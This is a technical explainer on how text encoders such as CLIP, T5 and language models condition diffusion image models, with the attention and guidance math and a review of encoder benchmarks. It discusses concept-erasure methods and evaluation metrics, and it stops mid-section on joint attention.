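# How text encoders condition diffusion image models, and what this means for removing concepts

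## What a diffusion model does with a prompt, and what removing a concept means

A text-to-image diffusion model is a system of neural networks that produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. It starts from random noise and removes the noise over a series of steps until an image remains. These models learn from huge collections of captioned pictures scraped from the internet, so they can also reproduce things people have good reason to object to, such as a painter's style, a private person's face, a copyrighted cartoon character or nudity. Concept removal (also called erasure or unlearning) means changing a trained model, or the way people run it, so that it stops producing one such thing. The alternative is to clean the data and train again, which for Stable Diffusion 2 would take roughly 150,000 GPU-hours according to *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*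 (Lee, Mai and colleagues, 2025).

The simplest way to try to remove a concept is to ask the model to forget it. For example, a user might write "Please forget anything about Vincent van Gogh" and ask for a picture of him in the same prompt. A chat assistant can often comply with such an instruction. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, gave diffusion models the same request, and the models still produced images of van Gogh. Following the prompt through the system helps show why this might happen.

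### From the sentence to the picture

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into word pieces, keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones into fragments. The text encoder then turns the pieces into token embeddings, a sequence with one vector per piece. Some encoders also supply a pooled embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Newer systems use T5 (a text-only language model) or a large language model, and the outputs of these encoders differ considerably. The rest of the system receives only vectors, so the word "forget" reaches it as one or more vectors among the others.

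The denoiser makes the image. It is either a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its input and enlarges it again, or a transformer, which treats the image as a sequence of patches. In most current systems, it works on a latent, a grid of numbers much smaller than the picture it represents, rather than on pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work behind Stable Diffusion, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) separately trained an image encoder that compresses a picture into a latent and an image decoder that turns a latent back into a picture. With a downsampling factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. Most of the bits in a digital image record detail that viewers barely notice, so the compression saves a lot of computation with little visible loss. When a user generates an image, the decoder runs only once,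 after the denoiser has finished.

Training the denoiser goes as follows. Take the latent $z_0$ of a training image, draw random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, and mix the two in a proportion that depends on a time $t$. Call the mixture $z_t$. Older models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, learn to guess the noise in the mixture by minimising

$$L_{\text{noise}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

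where $c$ is the encoded prompt, $\theta$ stands for the denoiser's weights, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the guess, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images, noise draws and times. To generate a picture, the sampler begins with pure noise, asks the denoiser for its guess, takes some of the guessed noise away, and repeats.

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, two transformer models, belong to a newer family called flow models. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, mix image and noise along a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t\epsilon$. Along that line the latent moves at the constant velocity $\epsilon - z_0$, and this velocity is what the network learns to predict:

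$$L_{\text{velocity}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(z_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - z_0)\big\|^2$$

The sampler starts at $t=1$, which is pure noise, and takes small steps against the predicted velocity until it reaches $t=0$. *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) groups both families under iterative generation because in both a sampler keeps updating a single state. Each step requires at least one run of the network, and a straight path needs fewer steps than a curved one.

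On the straight path, the noise can be computed from the velocity as $\epsilon = z_t + (1-t)v$. Esser and colleagues give the general conversion. A removal method that consists only of arithmetic on noise predictions therefore has a counterpart for flow models, at least in theory. The conversion doesn't help adapt a method that rewrites particular layers of a U-Net.

### Attention and guidance

Up to now $c$ has simply sat inside the brackets. The prompt reaches the image mainly through attention layers in the denoiser, and in the version that Rombach and colleagues introduced for this purpose, cross-attention, they compute

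$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = \varphi(z_t)W_Q,\quad K = cW_K,\quad V = cW_V$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ holds the denoiser's current features, with one row per image position, and $c$ has one row per text token. The learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce the queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$. The product $QK^\top$ gives a matching score for every pair of image position and token, where $K^\top$ is $K$ with rows and columns swapped. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector, keeps the scores from getting too large. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials for that image position, which gives positive weights that sum to one. Each position then receives the weighted average of the value vectors.

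Attention weights are always positive, so in a prompt such as "forget van Gogh", the name can get very little weight but not a negative one. The word "forget" can change the vectors of neighbouring words inside the text encoder, draw some attention weight away from them, or add a value vector of its own. None of these effects deletes the name unless training happened to teach the networks to treat the phrase that way.

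There is one explicit subtraction in the usual pipeline, and it happens during sampling. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), Ho and Salimans train a single network to work both with and without a condition, by replacing the condition at random with an empty one, $\varnothing$. For text models the empty condition can be an empty caption. At each sampling step the denoiser then runs twice, and the sampler combines the results:

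$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

The combined prediction $\tilde\epsilon$ replaces the plain one, and $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s=1$ the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1 it exaggerates the difference the prompt made and makes the outputs somewhat less varied. Ho and Salimans write $(1+w)$ times the prompted prediction minus $w$ times the unprompted one, so their $w$ is $s-1$, which matters when comparing settings between papers. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) lists GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted the technique. Flow models use the same formula with velocities in place of noise.

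In the van Gogh prompt, the instruction and the name are both part of $c$, so guidance amplifies the effect of the whole prompt, including the name. To subtract van Gogh, the user has to put his name in a negative prompt, which replaces $\varnothing$.

### What counts as removal

Lee and colleagues define concept removal by two conditions. Let $G$ be the model after the change, $F$ a recognition model that identifies what an image shows, and $k^\star$ the target concept. For every prompt $q$ that contains $k^\star$, we should have $F(G(q)) \neq k^\star$. For every other concept $k$ that a prompt $q$ contains, we should still have $F(G(q)) = k$.

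That already contains two of the three tests that researchers now apply, which are that the target no longer appears and that everything else survives (this report calls the latter retention). The words "every prompt" imply the third. People can describe a van Gogh without naming him, so the removal also has to hold under other wordings. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026), a typical recent paper, separately measures direct requests, paraphrases, neighbouring concepts and adversarial attacks. In an adversarial attack, an optimisation procedure searches for any input that brings the concept back, and that input may be gibberish to a human reader.

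*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) states the first two requirements more strictly. For a target prompt, the changed model must share no possible output with the original. For any other prompt, it may produce only images that the original could have produced. Nobody can check these requirements exhaustively. The paper also allows a looser version of the second, in which the changed model's images need only be similar enough to the original's.

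Neither definition specifies what should replace the removed concept; this substitute is called the anchor concept. In Liu and colleagues' example, a request for a Van Gogh style picture of a man walking through wheat fields should produce what the same request produces without the style. That seems right for a style, but the right substitute for a person is less clear. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) note in *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* that Barack Obama could be replaced with "person", "African American" or "U.S. president", and they leave the choice to the user. All three tests concern pictures, so a model could pass them with the concept still somewhere in its weights.

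### The usual scores and their weak points

For the first test, researchers generate images from prompts that name the target and use a classifier or detector to count how often it still appears. They use NudeNet for exposed body parts, ResNet-50 for common objects, a celebrity detector for faces and a style classifier for painters. These tools make mistakes. In *VisualErase* (2026), NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 images from an attacked model, while a stricter protocol found recognisable anatomy in none of them. Armour, puppets, covered people and blurred patches had triggered the detector. The stricter protocol also made errors, missing four of 19 positive cases in a check. Nudity counts from different papers are also hard to compare because NudeNet thresholds vary. *VisualErase* uses 0.45, *Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.6, and *Example-Based Spatial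 Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8, explicitly to reduce false positives.

The names of the scores can also mislead. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, define "erasure success rate" by counting the images in which the classifier still finds the target, so lower is better. Lee and colleagues' "unlearning accuracy" counts the images in which the classifier does not find the target, so higher is better. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues use the same term for the classifier's accuracy on the removed concept, so lower is better.

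Retention scores mostly rest on cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point the same way regardless of their length:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the prompt and its vector for the finished image, often multiplied by 100. Cosine similarity runs from $-1$ for opposite directions to $1$ for the same direction. Researchers usually compute the score on captions from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and a higher score means the image fits its caption better. But few COCO captions have much to do with the removed concept. The score can stay high even when the model gets worse at generating the most closely related concepts, as *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out. Lee and colleagues therefore report retention separately for the target's own domain (other painters, if the target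 is a painter) and for everything else. Zhang, Sun and colleagues caution more generally that CLIP-based similarity may miss perceptual or semantic aspects of a concept.

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the standard score for image quality. It passes two sets of images through a recognition network, summarises each set's features by their mean and covariance, and measures the distance between these summaries. A lower score is better. Because FID compares whole sets, it does not measure whether any single image matches its prompt. Chatthee and colleagues replaced it with a newer distance called CMMD because they considered its estimates steadier and more consistent with human judgement.

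A removal score on its own can be close to meaningless, because a model that no longer follows prompts in general will also fail to paint in Van Gogh's style. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that a method called SAeUron scored 100% on removal from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the mean CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 25.75 to 14.07.

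For other wordings, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that bring the target back. Any errors the detector makes affect this rate, as the 36 flagged images show. The rate also covers only the attacks that somebody tried, so a low rate is weaker evidence that the concept is gone than a high rate is that it remains.

### Four places to intervene

Someone who wants a concept gone can act on the prompt, the text encoder, the sampling rule or the denoiser's weights.

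The van Gogh instruction acts on the prompt. A more cautious operator can also have a language model rewrite or refuse a request before it reaches the image model. In the text encoder, an engineer can retrain the network so that "van Gogh" produces roughly the same vectors as "artist", or leave the network unchanged and edit the vectors it outputs. Kim and Qi see a practical advantage in retraining, because the changed encoder can be moved to any other image model that depends on the same one. In the sampling rule, an operator can add or replace a term in the guidance formula so that each step moves away from the target concept.

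The remaining option is to change the denoiser's weights. Many methods change only $W_K$ and $W_V$, the matrices through which the text enters cross-attention, while others retrain larger parts of the network. To train fewer parameters, methods often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix and trains two much smaller matrices whose product is added to it.

These places also differ in who can undo the change. A person who runs the model on their own computer controls the prompt and the sampling rule, and can remove a safeguard that relies on either. If the original text encoder is public, that person can put it back. Chatthee and colleagues compare their method only with others that edit the weights directly, because a user can remove a detachable module. Edited weights have no separate part to remove, but they offer no protection against someone who kept a copy of the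 original model.

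## What each kind of text encoder produces

The information in a text encoder's vectors depends on the task the encoder was trained on. Developers of image models usually take an encoder trained for another purpose, freeze its weights, and train the denoiser to use its output. If the encoder gives "a room with a piano" and "a room with no piano" nearly the same vectors, the denoiser has almost no information to distinguish them. CLIP, T5 and large language models were each trained on a different task.

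### CLIP

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a single vector. Training takes a batch of $N$ pictures with their captions, compares every picture with every caption, and raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs relative to all the others. If $u_i$ is the vector of picture $i$ and $w_i$ the vector of its caption, both scaled to length one, the loss is

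$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot w_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot w_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot w_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot w_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The first logarithm is for choosing a caption for picture $i$, and the second is for choosing a picture for caption $i$. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates close candidates.

The wrong captions in a batch mostly describe unrelated pictures, so the encoder can tell "a dog chasing a cat across a lawn" from "a plate of pasta" and "the Eiffel Tower at night" just by registering a dog, a cat and a lawn. Which animal does the chasing affects the loss only if the batch also contains a caption with the roles reversed. The same applies to negation. People write captions about what a picture shows, so negated captions are rare, and a batch will hardly ever contain two that differ only by a "no" or "not".

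*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) tested this with a benchmark called NegBench. In one task, a model has to find images for a query that asks for one thing and excludes another. In the other, it has to pick the caption that fits an image from several, some of which state that an object is absent. On the negated captions, CLIP-type models often did about as well as random guessing. This result applies to the pooled embedding, which is the vector CLIP compares with images. Image models mostly use the token embeddings, so the result makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that "no" has little effect on those too.

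CLIP's text encoders are small. The one in SDXL and FLUX.1 has 123 million parameters. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested the larger CLIP-H, which has 354 million. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens. Its pooled embedding comes from a special end token after the prompt, and the training loss applies only to this embedding, so training does not require the vector at "Gogh" to mean anything by itself. The vector at "Gogh" is still useful to a denoiser because the end token has to gather its information from the words before it.

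### T5

T5 has an encoder, which reads a passage, and a decoder, which writes one. Its training hides short spans of a text and has the decoder write the missing words:

$$L = -\sum_k \log p\big(y_k \mid y_{<k},\, \text{Enc}(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the text with gaps, $\text{Enc}(\tilde{x})$ is the encoder's vectors for it, and $y_k$ is the $k$-th missing token. In "The aquarium was empty, so there were ___ fish in it", the nouns alone aren't enough to predict the missing word, so the encoder's vectors have to preserve word order, grammar and small words. The loss applies to whatever the decoder takes from any of these vectors.

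Image models don't use T5's decoder. They use the output of the encoder's last layer, which has one vector per token. The usual version, T5-XXL, has an encoder with 4.7 billion parameters, nearly forty times as many as the small CLIP encoder. T5Gemma is a newer model with the same encoder-decoder design, which Google made by converting its Gemma language model.

To exclude something from an image, a model needs text vectors that preserve the meaning of "no" and a denoiser that has learned to leave things out in response to them. The denoiser learns from captions that overwhelmingly describe what is in the image, so it sees few examples of exclusion.

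### Language models

The language models in question are decoder-only: a single stack of layers, trained to predict each token from those before it.

$$L = -\sum_k \log p(x_k \mid x_{<k})$$

To use a language model as a text encoder, an engineer runs the prompt through it once, without generating any text, and collects the network's internal vectors for each token. Wang and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, including embedding models, which are language models trained further to produce one good summary vector per text. Some language models used as encoders are vision-language models, which have also learned to process images.

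Much of a capable chat model's understanding can go missing when the model is used as a text encoder. *GRAN-TED* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with TED-6K, a text-only test of 6,641 items. Each item has a detailed caption, one true statement about it, and false statements that differ in some detail such as a number or a position. Qwen3-8B, a chat model from Alibaba, got 97.9% right when it answered questions about this material in words. Li and colleagues then froze the same model, took its last-layer vectors, and trained a two-layer network to condense the vectors of each text into one. An item counted as correct if the true statement's vector was the closest to the caption's. Qwen3-8B scored 53.6% by this method, where guessing would give 25%.

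Part of that drop may come from the small network, which was trained on a different task (matching two descriptions of the same image). But a denoiser also receives the vectors from one pass through the model, not the answer the model would have gone on to write. So a chat assistant's ability to comply with "forget van Gogh" may not carry over to an image model that uses the same network as its encoder.

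### Where an instruction stands in the prompt

Inside a text encoder, attention lets tokens draw on one another much as image positions draw on text in the denoiser. T5's encoder is bidirectional, so every token draws on every other. CLIP and decoder-only language models use causal attention, in which a token draws only on itself and on what came before. With attention weights $a_{ij}$ and value vectors $v_j$, the output at position $i$ is

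$$o_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Language models need this restriction because the token they must predict would otherwise be visible during training. The restriction applies in every layer. After the first layer, the vector at position $i$ depends only on tokens 1 to $i$. Each later layer combines only vectors from positions 1 to $i$, so this remains true through the last layer. The vectors for the beginning of a prompt are therefore the same whatever text follows.

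In the prompt "a portrait of van Gogh, but forget van Gogh", CLIP gives the first "van Gogh" the same vectors as in plain "a portrait of van Gogh", and the later instruction can't change them. If the instruction comes first, it can change everything after it, including both mentions of the name. A system prompt can do the same because it comes before the user's text. In T5, the instruction can affect the name whether it comes before or after it. With either encoder, the instruction has this effect only if training taught the encoder to use it that way.

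Length limits make the end of a prompt an even worse place for an instruction. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) follows the common practice of cutting off the end of long prompts, in its case after 256 tokens for most encoders, so the encoder never receives an instruction beyond that point.

Tokens after the last word matter because causal attention lets them draw on the complete prompt. This is why CLIP takes its pooled embedding from the end token. Short prompts also need padding, filler tokens that bring the sequence to a fixed length. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a prompt of ten tokens plus the start and end markers leaves 65 of the 77 positions for padding. The usual pipeline runs these positions through CLIP like any others, so they can also pick up the prompt's content. Altering only the vectors at "van" and "Gogh" may therefore leave traces of the painter in every padding position.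 Many systems with longer sequences avoid this with a padding mask, which excludes the filler from attention.

*DiT-Air* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares causal and bidirectional attention using two CLIPs trained at Apple, one of each kind, with each serving as the encoder for the same image model. The two were practically equal as CLIP models, both classifying 80.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The image model did somewhat better with the bidirectional one, scoring 70.4 rather than 68.3 on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions. Chen and colleagues suspect that bidirectional vectors suit the denoiser's own attention better. But the causal CLIP took its pooled embedding from the last token, while the bidirectional one averaged over all tokens, so the difference in pooling may explain some of the improvement.

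### Which layer to use

A network of 30 or 50 layers produces a vector for every token at every layer, so the designers of an image model must choose which layer to use. Most choose the last layer or the one before it. With CLIP, the choice hardly matters. Chen and colleagues tried five layers, and their GenEval score stayed between 68.3 and 70.6.

The choice of layer matters a great deal for decoder-only models. Their last layer serves to predict the next token, so at "van" it should mainly hold information for predicting "Gogh", which is of little use for generating an image. Wang and colleagues tested this in the most tightly controlled of the encoder comparisons. They trained 27 image models with the U-Net architecture of Stable Diffusion 2 on 46 million captioned pictures, changing only the encoder, the way of extracting its vectors, and a linear layer that fits them to the U-Net. Training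 each model took about a week on 32 processors. They then generated images for the 1,600 prompts of GenAI-Bench, which covers counting, comparison, negation and other skills, and used GPT-4o to score how well each image matched its prompt on a scale from 0 to 1.

With Mistral-7B as the encoder, the last layer scored 0.675 and a middle layer, the 15th, scored 0.725. T5's last layer scored 0.741, better than any single Mistral layer that they tried. Wang and colleagues then averaged all the layers, after normalising each:

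$$c = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

$L$ is now the number of layers and $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$. LayerNorm shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. In many language models the vectors grow longer with depth, so a plain average would consist mostly of the late layers. Mistral scored 0.731 with the plain average and 0.769 with the normalised one.

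| Encoder | All prompts, last layer | All prompts, normalised average | Negation prompts, last layer | Negation prompts, normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H | 0.622 | not tested | 0.480 | not tested |
| T5-XXL | 0.741 | 0.747 | 0.599 | 0.617 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.675 | 0.769 | 0.524 | 0.630 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.683 | 0.740 | 0.552 | 0.589 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.675 | 0.744 | 0.542 | 0.628 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.710 | 0.753 | 0.544 | 0.651 |
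| bge-Gemma2 (embedding model) | 0.737 | 0.789 | 0.623 | 0.712 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that most language models beat T5 when all their layers are used, but their own figures are a little less favourable. T5 also gains slightly from averaging its layers. Repeated runs differ by 0.003 to 0.004, so its score of 0.747 is level with Llama 3 and ahead of Qwen2. The size of the lead also depends on which model does the scoring. When the benchmark's original scoring model replaced GPT-4o, T5's last layer scored 0.795, Mistral's average 0.799 and bge-Gemma2's 0.801, and Mistral fell just below T5 on the negation prompts. Wang and colleagues reasonably preferred GPT-4o because it separated similar models better and came closer to human impressions, but the evidence that an ordinary language model conveys "not" better than T5 comes only from GPT-4o's scores.

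Li and colleagues took the idea a step further and let training choose the weight of each layer:

$$c = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\alpha_\ell\,\text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell), \qquad \alpha_\ell = \frac{e^{w_\ell}}{\sum_m e^{w_m}}$$

The $w_\ell$ are learned weights, one per layer. When Li and colleagues let them change throughout the image model's training, the model scored slightly lower on GenAI-Bench than it did with a plain normalised average (75.94 against 76.17). When they froze the weights after the first two thirds of training, the score rose to 77.01. They argue that a denoiser learns coarse shapes first and fine detail later, so the best mixture of layers keeps shifting and the denoiser never gets a stable input. The differences in score are small, but the weights they plotted were indeed still changing after 200,000 steps.

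### Why the comparisons disagree

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, CLIP scored far below every other encoder except one embedding model that also did poorly. Chen and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They trained a small diffusion transformer on 1.5 billion captioned images with each of three encoders: their own bidirectional CLIP (335 million parameters), their own language model (2.8 billion) and the public T5-XXL. On T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of attributes and relations between objects, CLIP scored 51.4, the language model 48.6 and T5 48.0. On GenEval, the language model scored 72.6, CLIP 70.4 and T5 65.3. T5 came last on nearly every measure of the finished images, even though the diffusion model trained with it had the lowest prediction error on held-out data.

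The causal version of Apple's CLIP also beat T5 on both benchmarks, so bidirectional attention does not explain CLIP's lead over T5. Apple's CLIP may be a better model than the public one that Wang and colleagues used. Two of the other measures it won on, CLIP score and PickScore, also use CLIP models to judge the images, which could favour a denoiser that works from CLIP vectors. The language model in this comparison used only its last layer. When Chen and colleagues combined two of its layers, one from the middle and one from three quarters of the way up, it scored 50.7 on T2I-CompBench and 73.0 on GenEval, which removes most of CLIP's advantage on the first and extends the language model's lead on the second.

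Zeng and colleagues, at Princeton, ranked the encoders differently again. They trained a transformer with cross-attention on 168 million images with long machine-written captions, and T5Gemma came first and FG-CLIP 2, a modern relative of CLIP, came last. The test prompts can run to 170 words, and long prompts suit CLIP least. FG-CLIP 2 also accepts only 196 tokens, while the other encoders got 256. The language models again supplied only their last layer. Their ranking below T5Gemma is consistent with the last-layer results of Wang and colleagues, but we can infer little from it about how they would perform with all their layers.

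The same experiments explain why so many image models use several encoders at once. Adding a second encoder to T5Gemma raised the score on DPG-Bench, a test of detailed prompts, from 84.66 to as much as 85.72. Each encoder brings its own adapter, a small network that converts its vectors for the denoiser, so Zeng and colleagues tested whether the extra adapter was responsible for the gain. Giving the denoiser the same T5Gemma vectors twice did little with one shared adapter, but with two separate adapters it raised the text-rendering score from 0.211 to 0.309, about as much as a different second encoder had. A single larger adapter did better still, scoring 86.33 on DPG-Bench and 0.414 on text rendering. Adding two more encoders to that setup raised the DPG-Bench score only to 86.47, though text rendering still rose to 0.491. Much of the apparent difference between encoders was therefore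 due to limited adapter capacity, and a comparison that uses small adapters may underrate any encoder whose vectors need more converting.

In Li and colleagues' tests on TED-6K, the language and vision-language models all scored at least 52.8%, compared with 44.6% for the last layer of UMT5-XXL (a multilingual T5) and 47.2% for that of AltCLIP. To check whether this text-only test predicts how well image models perform, they trained image models from scratch with eight encoder configurations. The correlation between TED-6K and GenAI-Bench scores was 0.99. Without UMT5-XXL, an extreme outlier on both, the published scores still give a correlation of about 0.96. However, UMT5-XXL does not represent the whole T5 family well, and the image test used only its last layer. Averaging its layers raised its TED-6K score to 51.4%, a far larger gain than T5-XXL showed in Wang and colleagues' experiment.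 TED-6K covers nine skills but not negation, so a high score does not show that an encoder represents "not" well.

Two sets of results conflict on whether learning from images improves a text encoder. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, gives better vectors than the text-only Qwen3-8B (56.8% against 55.8% with averaged layers). In Apple's tests, the text-only model did better on GenEval (72.6 against 70.0) but slightly worse on T2I-CompBench. Neither result is strong enough to settle the question.

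No single one of these rankings is a good basis for choosing an encoder. They compare particular models with particular layers, adapters and prompt lengths, each of which can change a score as much as the encoder's family does. Wang and colleagues found that guidance strength could affect their scores more than the choice of encoder, so they fixed it at 7.0, whereas Zeng and colleagues used 12.

### Which image models use which encoders

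Over time, developers have moved from CLIP to T5 and then to language models, but several widely used systems kept the older encoders alongside the newer ones. In those systems, more than one encoder processes a name, and editing one encoder doesn't change the others. Other recent systems, including Z-Image and Qwen-Image, went back to a single encoder. The direction of attention in each encoder determines its entry in the last column of the table.

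| Image model | Text encoder | Source | Can later words change the vectors of earlier ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | Zeng and colleagues | No |
| SDXL | Two CLIP encoders (123 and 694 million parameters) | Chen and colleagues | No |
| PixArt-α | Flan-T5-XXL (4.7 billion) | Chen and colleagues | Yes |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Two CLIP encoders (817 million together) and T5-XXL (4.7 billion) | Chen and colleagues | In T5 only |
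| FLUX.1 | CLIP (123 million) and T5-XXL (4.7 billion) | Chen and colleagues | In T5 only |
| SANA | Gemma 2 (2 billion) | Wang and colleagues | No |
| HiDream-I1 | CLIP, T5 and a language model | Zeng and colleagues | In T5 only |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model | Zeng and colleagues | No |
| DiT-Air/XXL | Bidirectional CLIP (335 million) and a language model (2.8 billion) | Chen and colleagues | In CLIP only |
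| i1 | Encoder of T5Gemma-2B | Zeng and colleagues | Yes |

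## How the encoded prompt enters the image model

Some models use a pooled embedding, which adjusts whole layers of the denoiser at once. The token embeddings enter through attention, so different parts of the image can draw on different words. In cross-attention, the denoiser uses the text embeddings to update the image features but doesn't update the text embeddings themselves. In joint attention, text and image tokens form one sequence, and the denoiser has either separate weights for the two or one shared set. These choices determine which weights an engineer can change without also changing how the model processes the image. They also determine whether the denoiser changes the encoder's vector at the "Gogh" token before the image features draw on it.

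### Cross-attention

Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the cross-attention that Rombach and colleagues designed. CLIP supplies 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. For a 512-pixel image, the U-Net's features at full latent resolution have 64 × 64 = 4,096 positions. A cross-attention layer turns these features into 4,096 queries and the text vectors into 77 keys and 77 values. It scores every query against every key, which makes 315,392 scores, and uses them to give each image position a weighted average of the 77 values. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in "heads" that each have their own small matrices. The layer multiplies the combined result by one more learned matrix, and the U-Net adds the output to the features at each position.

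The layer's output has one row per image position and none for the text, so the next cross-attention layer starts again from the encoder's vectors. In layer $i$,

$$K^{(i)} = cW_K^{(i)}, \qquad V^{(i)} = cW_V^{(i)}$$

and neither expression contains the noisy latent $z_t$ or the time $t$. The key and value for "Gogh" in a given layer are therefore identical at the first sampling step and the last, and a program could compute them once per prompt. This is convenient for anyone who wants to edit the model. They can work out exactly what a change to $W_K$ or $W_V$ does to the key and value of a name without generating a single image.

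*SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) kept cross-attention and made the U-Net three times larger, mainly by adding attention blocks and by giving cross-attention the output of a second text encoder. Transformers can also use cross-attention, as PixArt-α does. In each of its layers, the image tokens attend to one another and then to the text. Chen and colleagues point out that the text vectors stay the same across all layers.

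### A pooled embedding that scales and shifts the layers

The second route began with transformers that generated images from a class label such as "goldfish", for which a single vector is enough. Esser and colleagues adopted it for Stable Diffusion 3. The denoiser converts the time $t$ and the pooled embedding $p$ into vectors of equal width and adds them. A learned matrix in each layer then turns the sum $m$ into a shift $\beta$, a scale $\gamma$ and a gate $g$:

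$$m = f(t) + h(p), \qquad (\beta, \gamma, g) = mW_{\text{mod}}$$

$$x \leftarrow x + g \odot F\big((1+\gamma)\odot \text{LayerNorm}(x) + \beta\big)$$

Here $x$ is a token's vector, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $F$ is either the attention operation or the feed-forward network, a small network that processes each token separately. The scale and shift change the input to $F$, and the gate controls how much of $F$'s output the model adds back. This method is called adaptive layer normalisation, or AdaLN.

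Every image token in a layer gets the same $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $g$, so a pooled embedding of "van Gogh" could push a whole picture towards thick brushstrokes but can't by itself confine them to the sky. Esser and colleagues note that a pooled embedding keeps only coarse information about the prompt, which is why their model also needs the token embeddings.

The pooled embedding may not be needed. Zeng and colleagues trained versions of their cross-attention transformer in which AdaLN received the time, the pooled embedding, both, or neither. They repeated the comparison with a small and a larger adapter between the encoder and the denoiser.

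| Input to AdaLN | DPG-Bench, small adapter | DPG-Bench, larger adapter | Text rendering, small adapter | Text rendering, larger adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and pooled embedding | 84.66 | 86.33 | 0.211 | 0.414 |
| Time only | 85.98 | 86.37 | 0.391 | 0.446 |
| Pooled embedding only | 82.58 | 84.71 | 0.185 | 0.418 |
| Nothing | 84.99 | 85.13 | 0.351 | 0.413 |

The pooled embedding made both scores worse with the small adapter, whether or not AdaLN also received the time, and made little difference with the larger one. Zeng and colleagues left AdaLN out of their final model, which cuts the cross-attention version with the small adapter from 0.89 to 0.66 billion parameters.

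Their pooled embedding was the average of the same T5Gemma vectors that the model already received through cross-attention, so it added little. A pooled embedding from a different encoder might contribute more. They also trained each version from scratch, and a finished model that relies on its pooled embedding could still perform worse without it. But a developer building a new model can probably omit the pooled embedding, which leaves one less route for a concept to reach the image model.

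### Joint attention

Esser and colleagues argued that feeding a fixed text representation into the denoiser is not ideal, and they let the text change along with the image. Their transformer keeps two streams of tokens, $X_I$ for the image and $X_T$ for the text, each with its own weights. In each block, the model normalises and modulates both streams, computes queries, keys and values for each with that stream's own matrices, and stacks the results:

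$$Q = \begin{bmatrix} X_I W_Q^I \\ X_T W_Q^T \end{bmatrix}, \qquad K = \begin{bmatrix} X_I W_K^I \\ X_T W_K^T \end{bmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{bmatrix} X_I W_V^I \\ X_T W_V^T \end{bmatrix}$$

(The superscripts $I$ and $T$ mark image and text. Only the $\top$ in $K^\top$ below means a transpose.) One attention operation then runs over the whole stack. The model splits the output into its image and text parts, adds each to its own stream through the gate, and then passes each stream through its own feed-forward network. The diagrams of FLUX.1 in *DifFRACT* (2026) show that the streams interact only inside the attention operation.

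The score matrix has four blocks. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, write it out for Z-Image, and the same form holds for models with separate weights:

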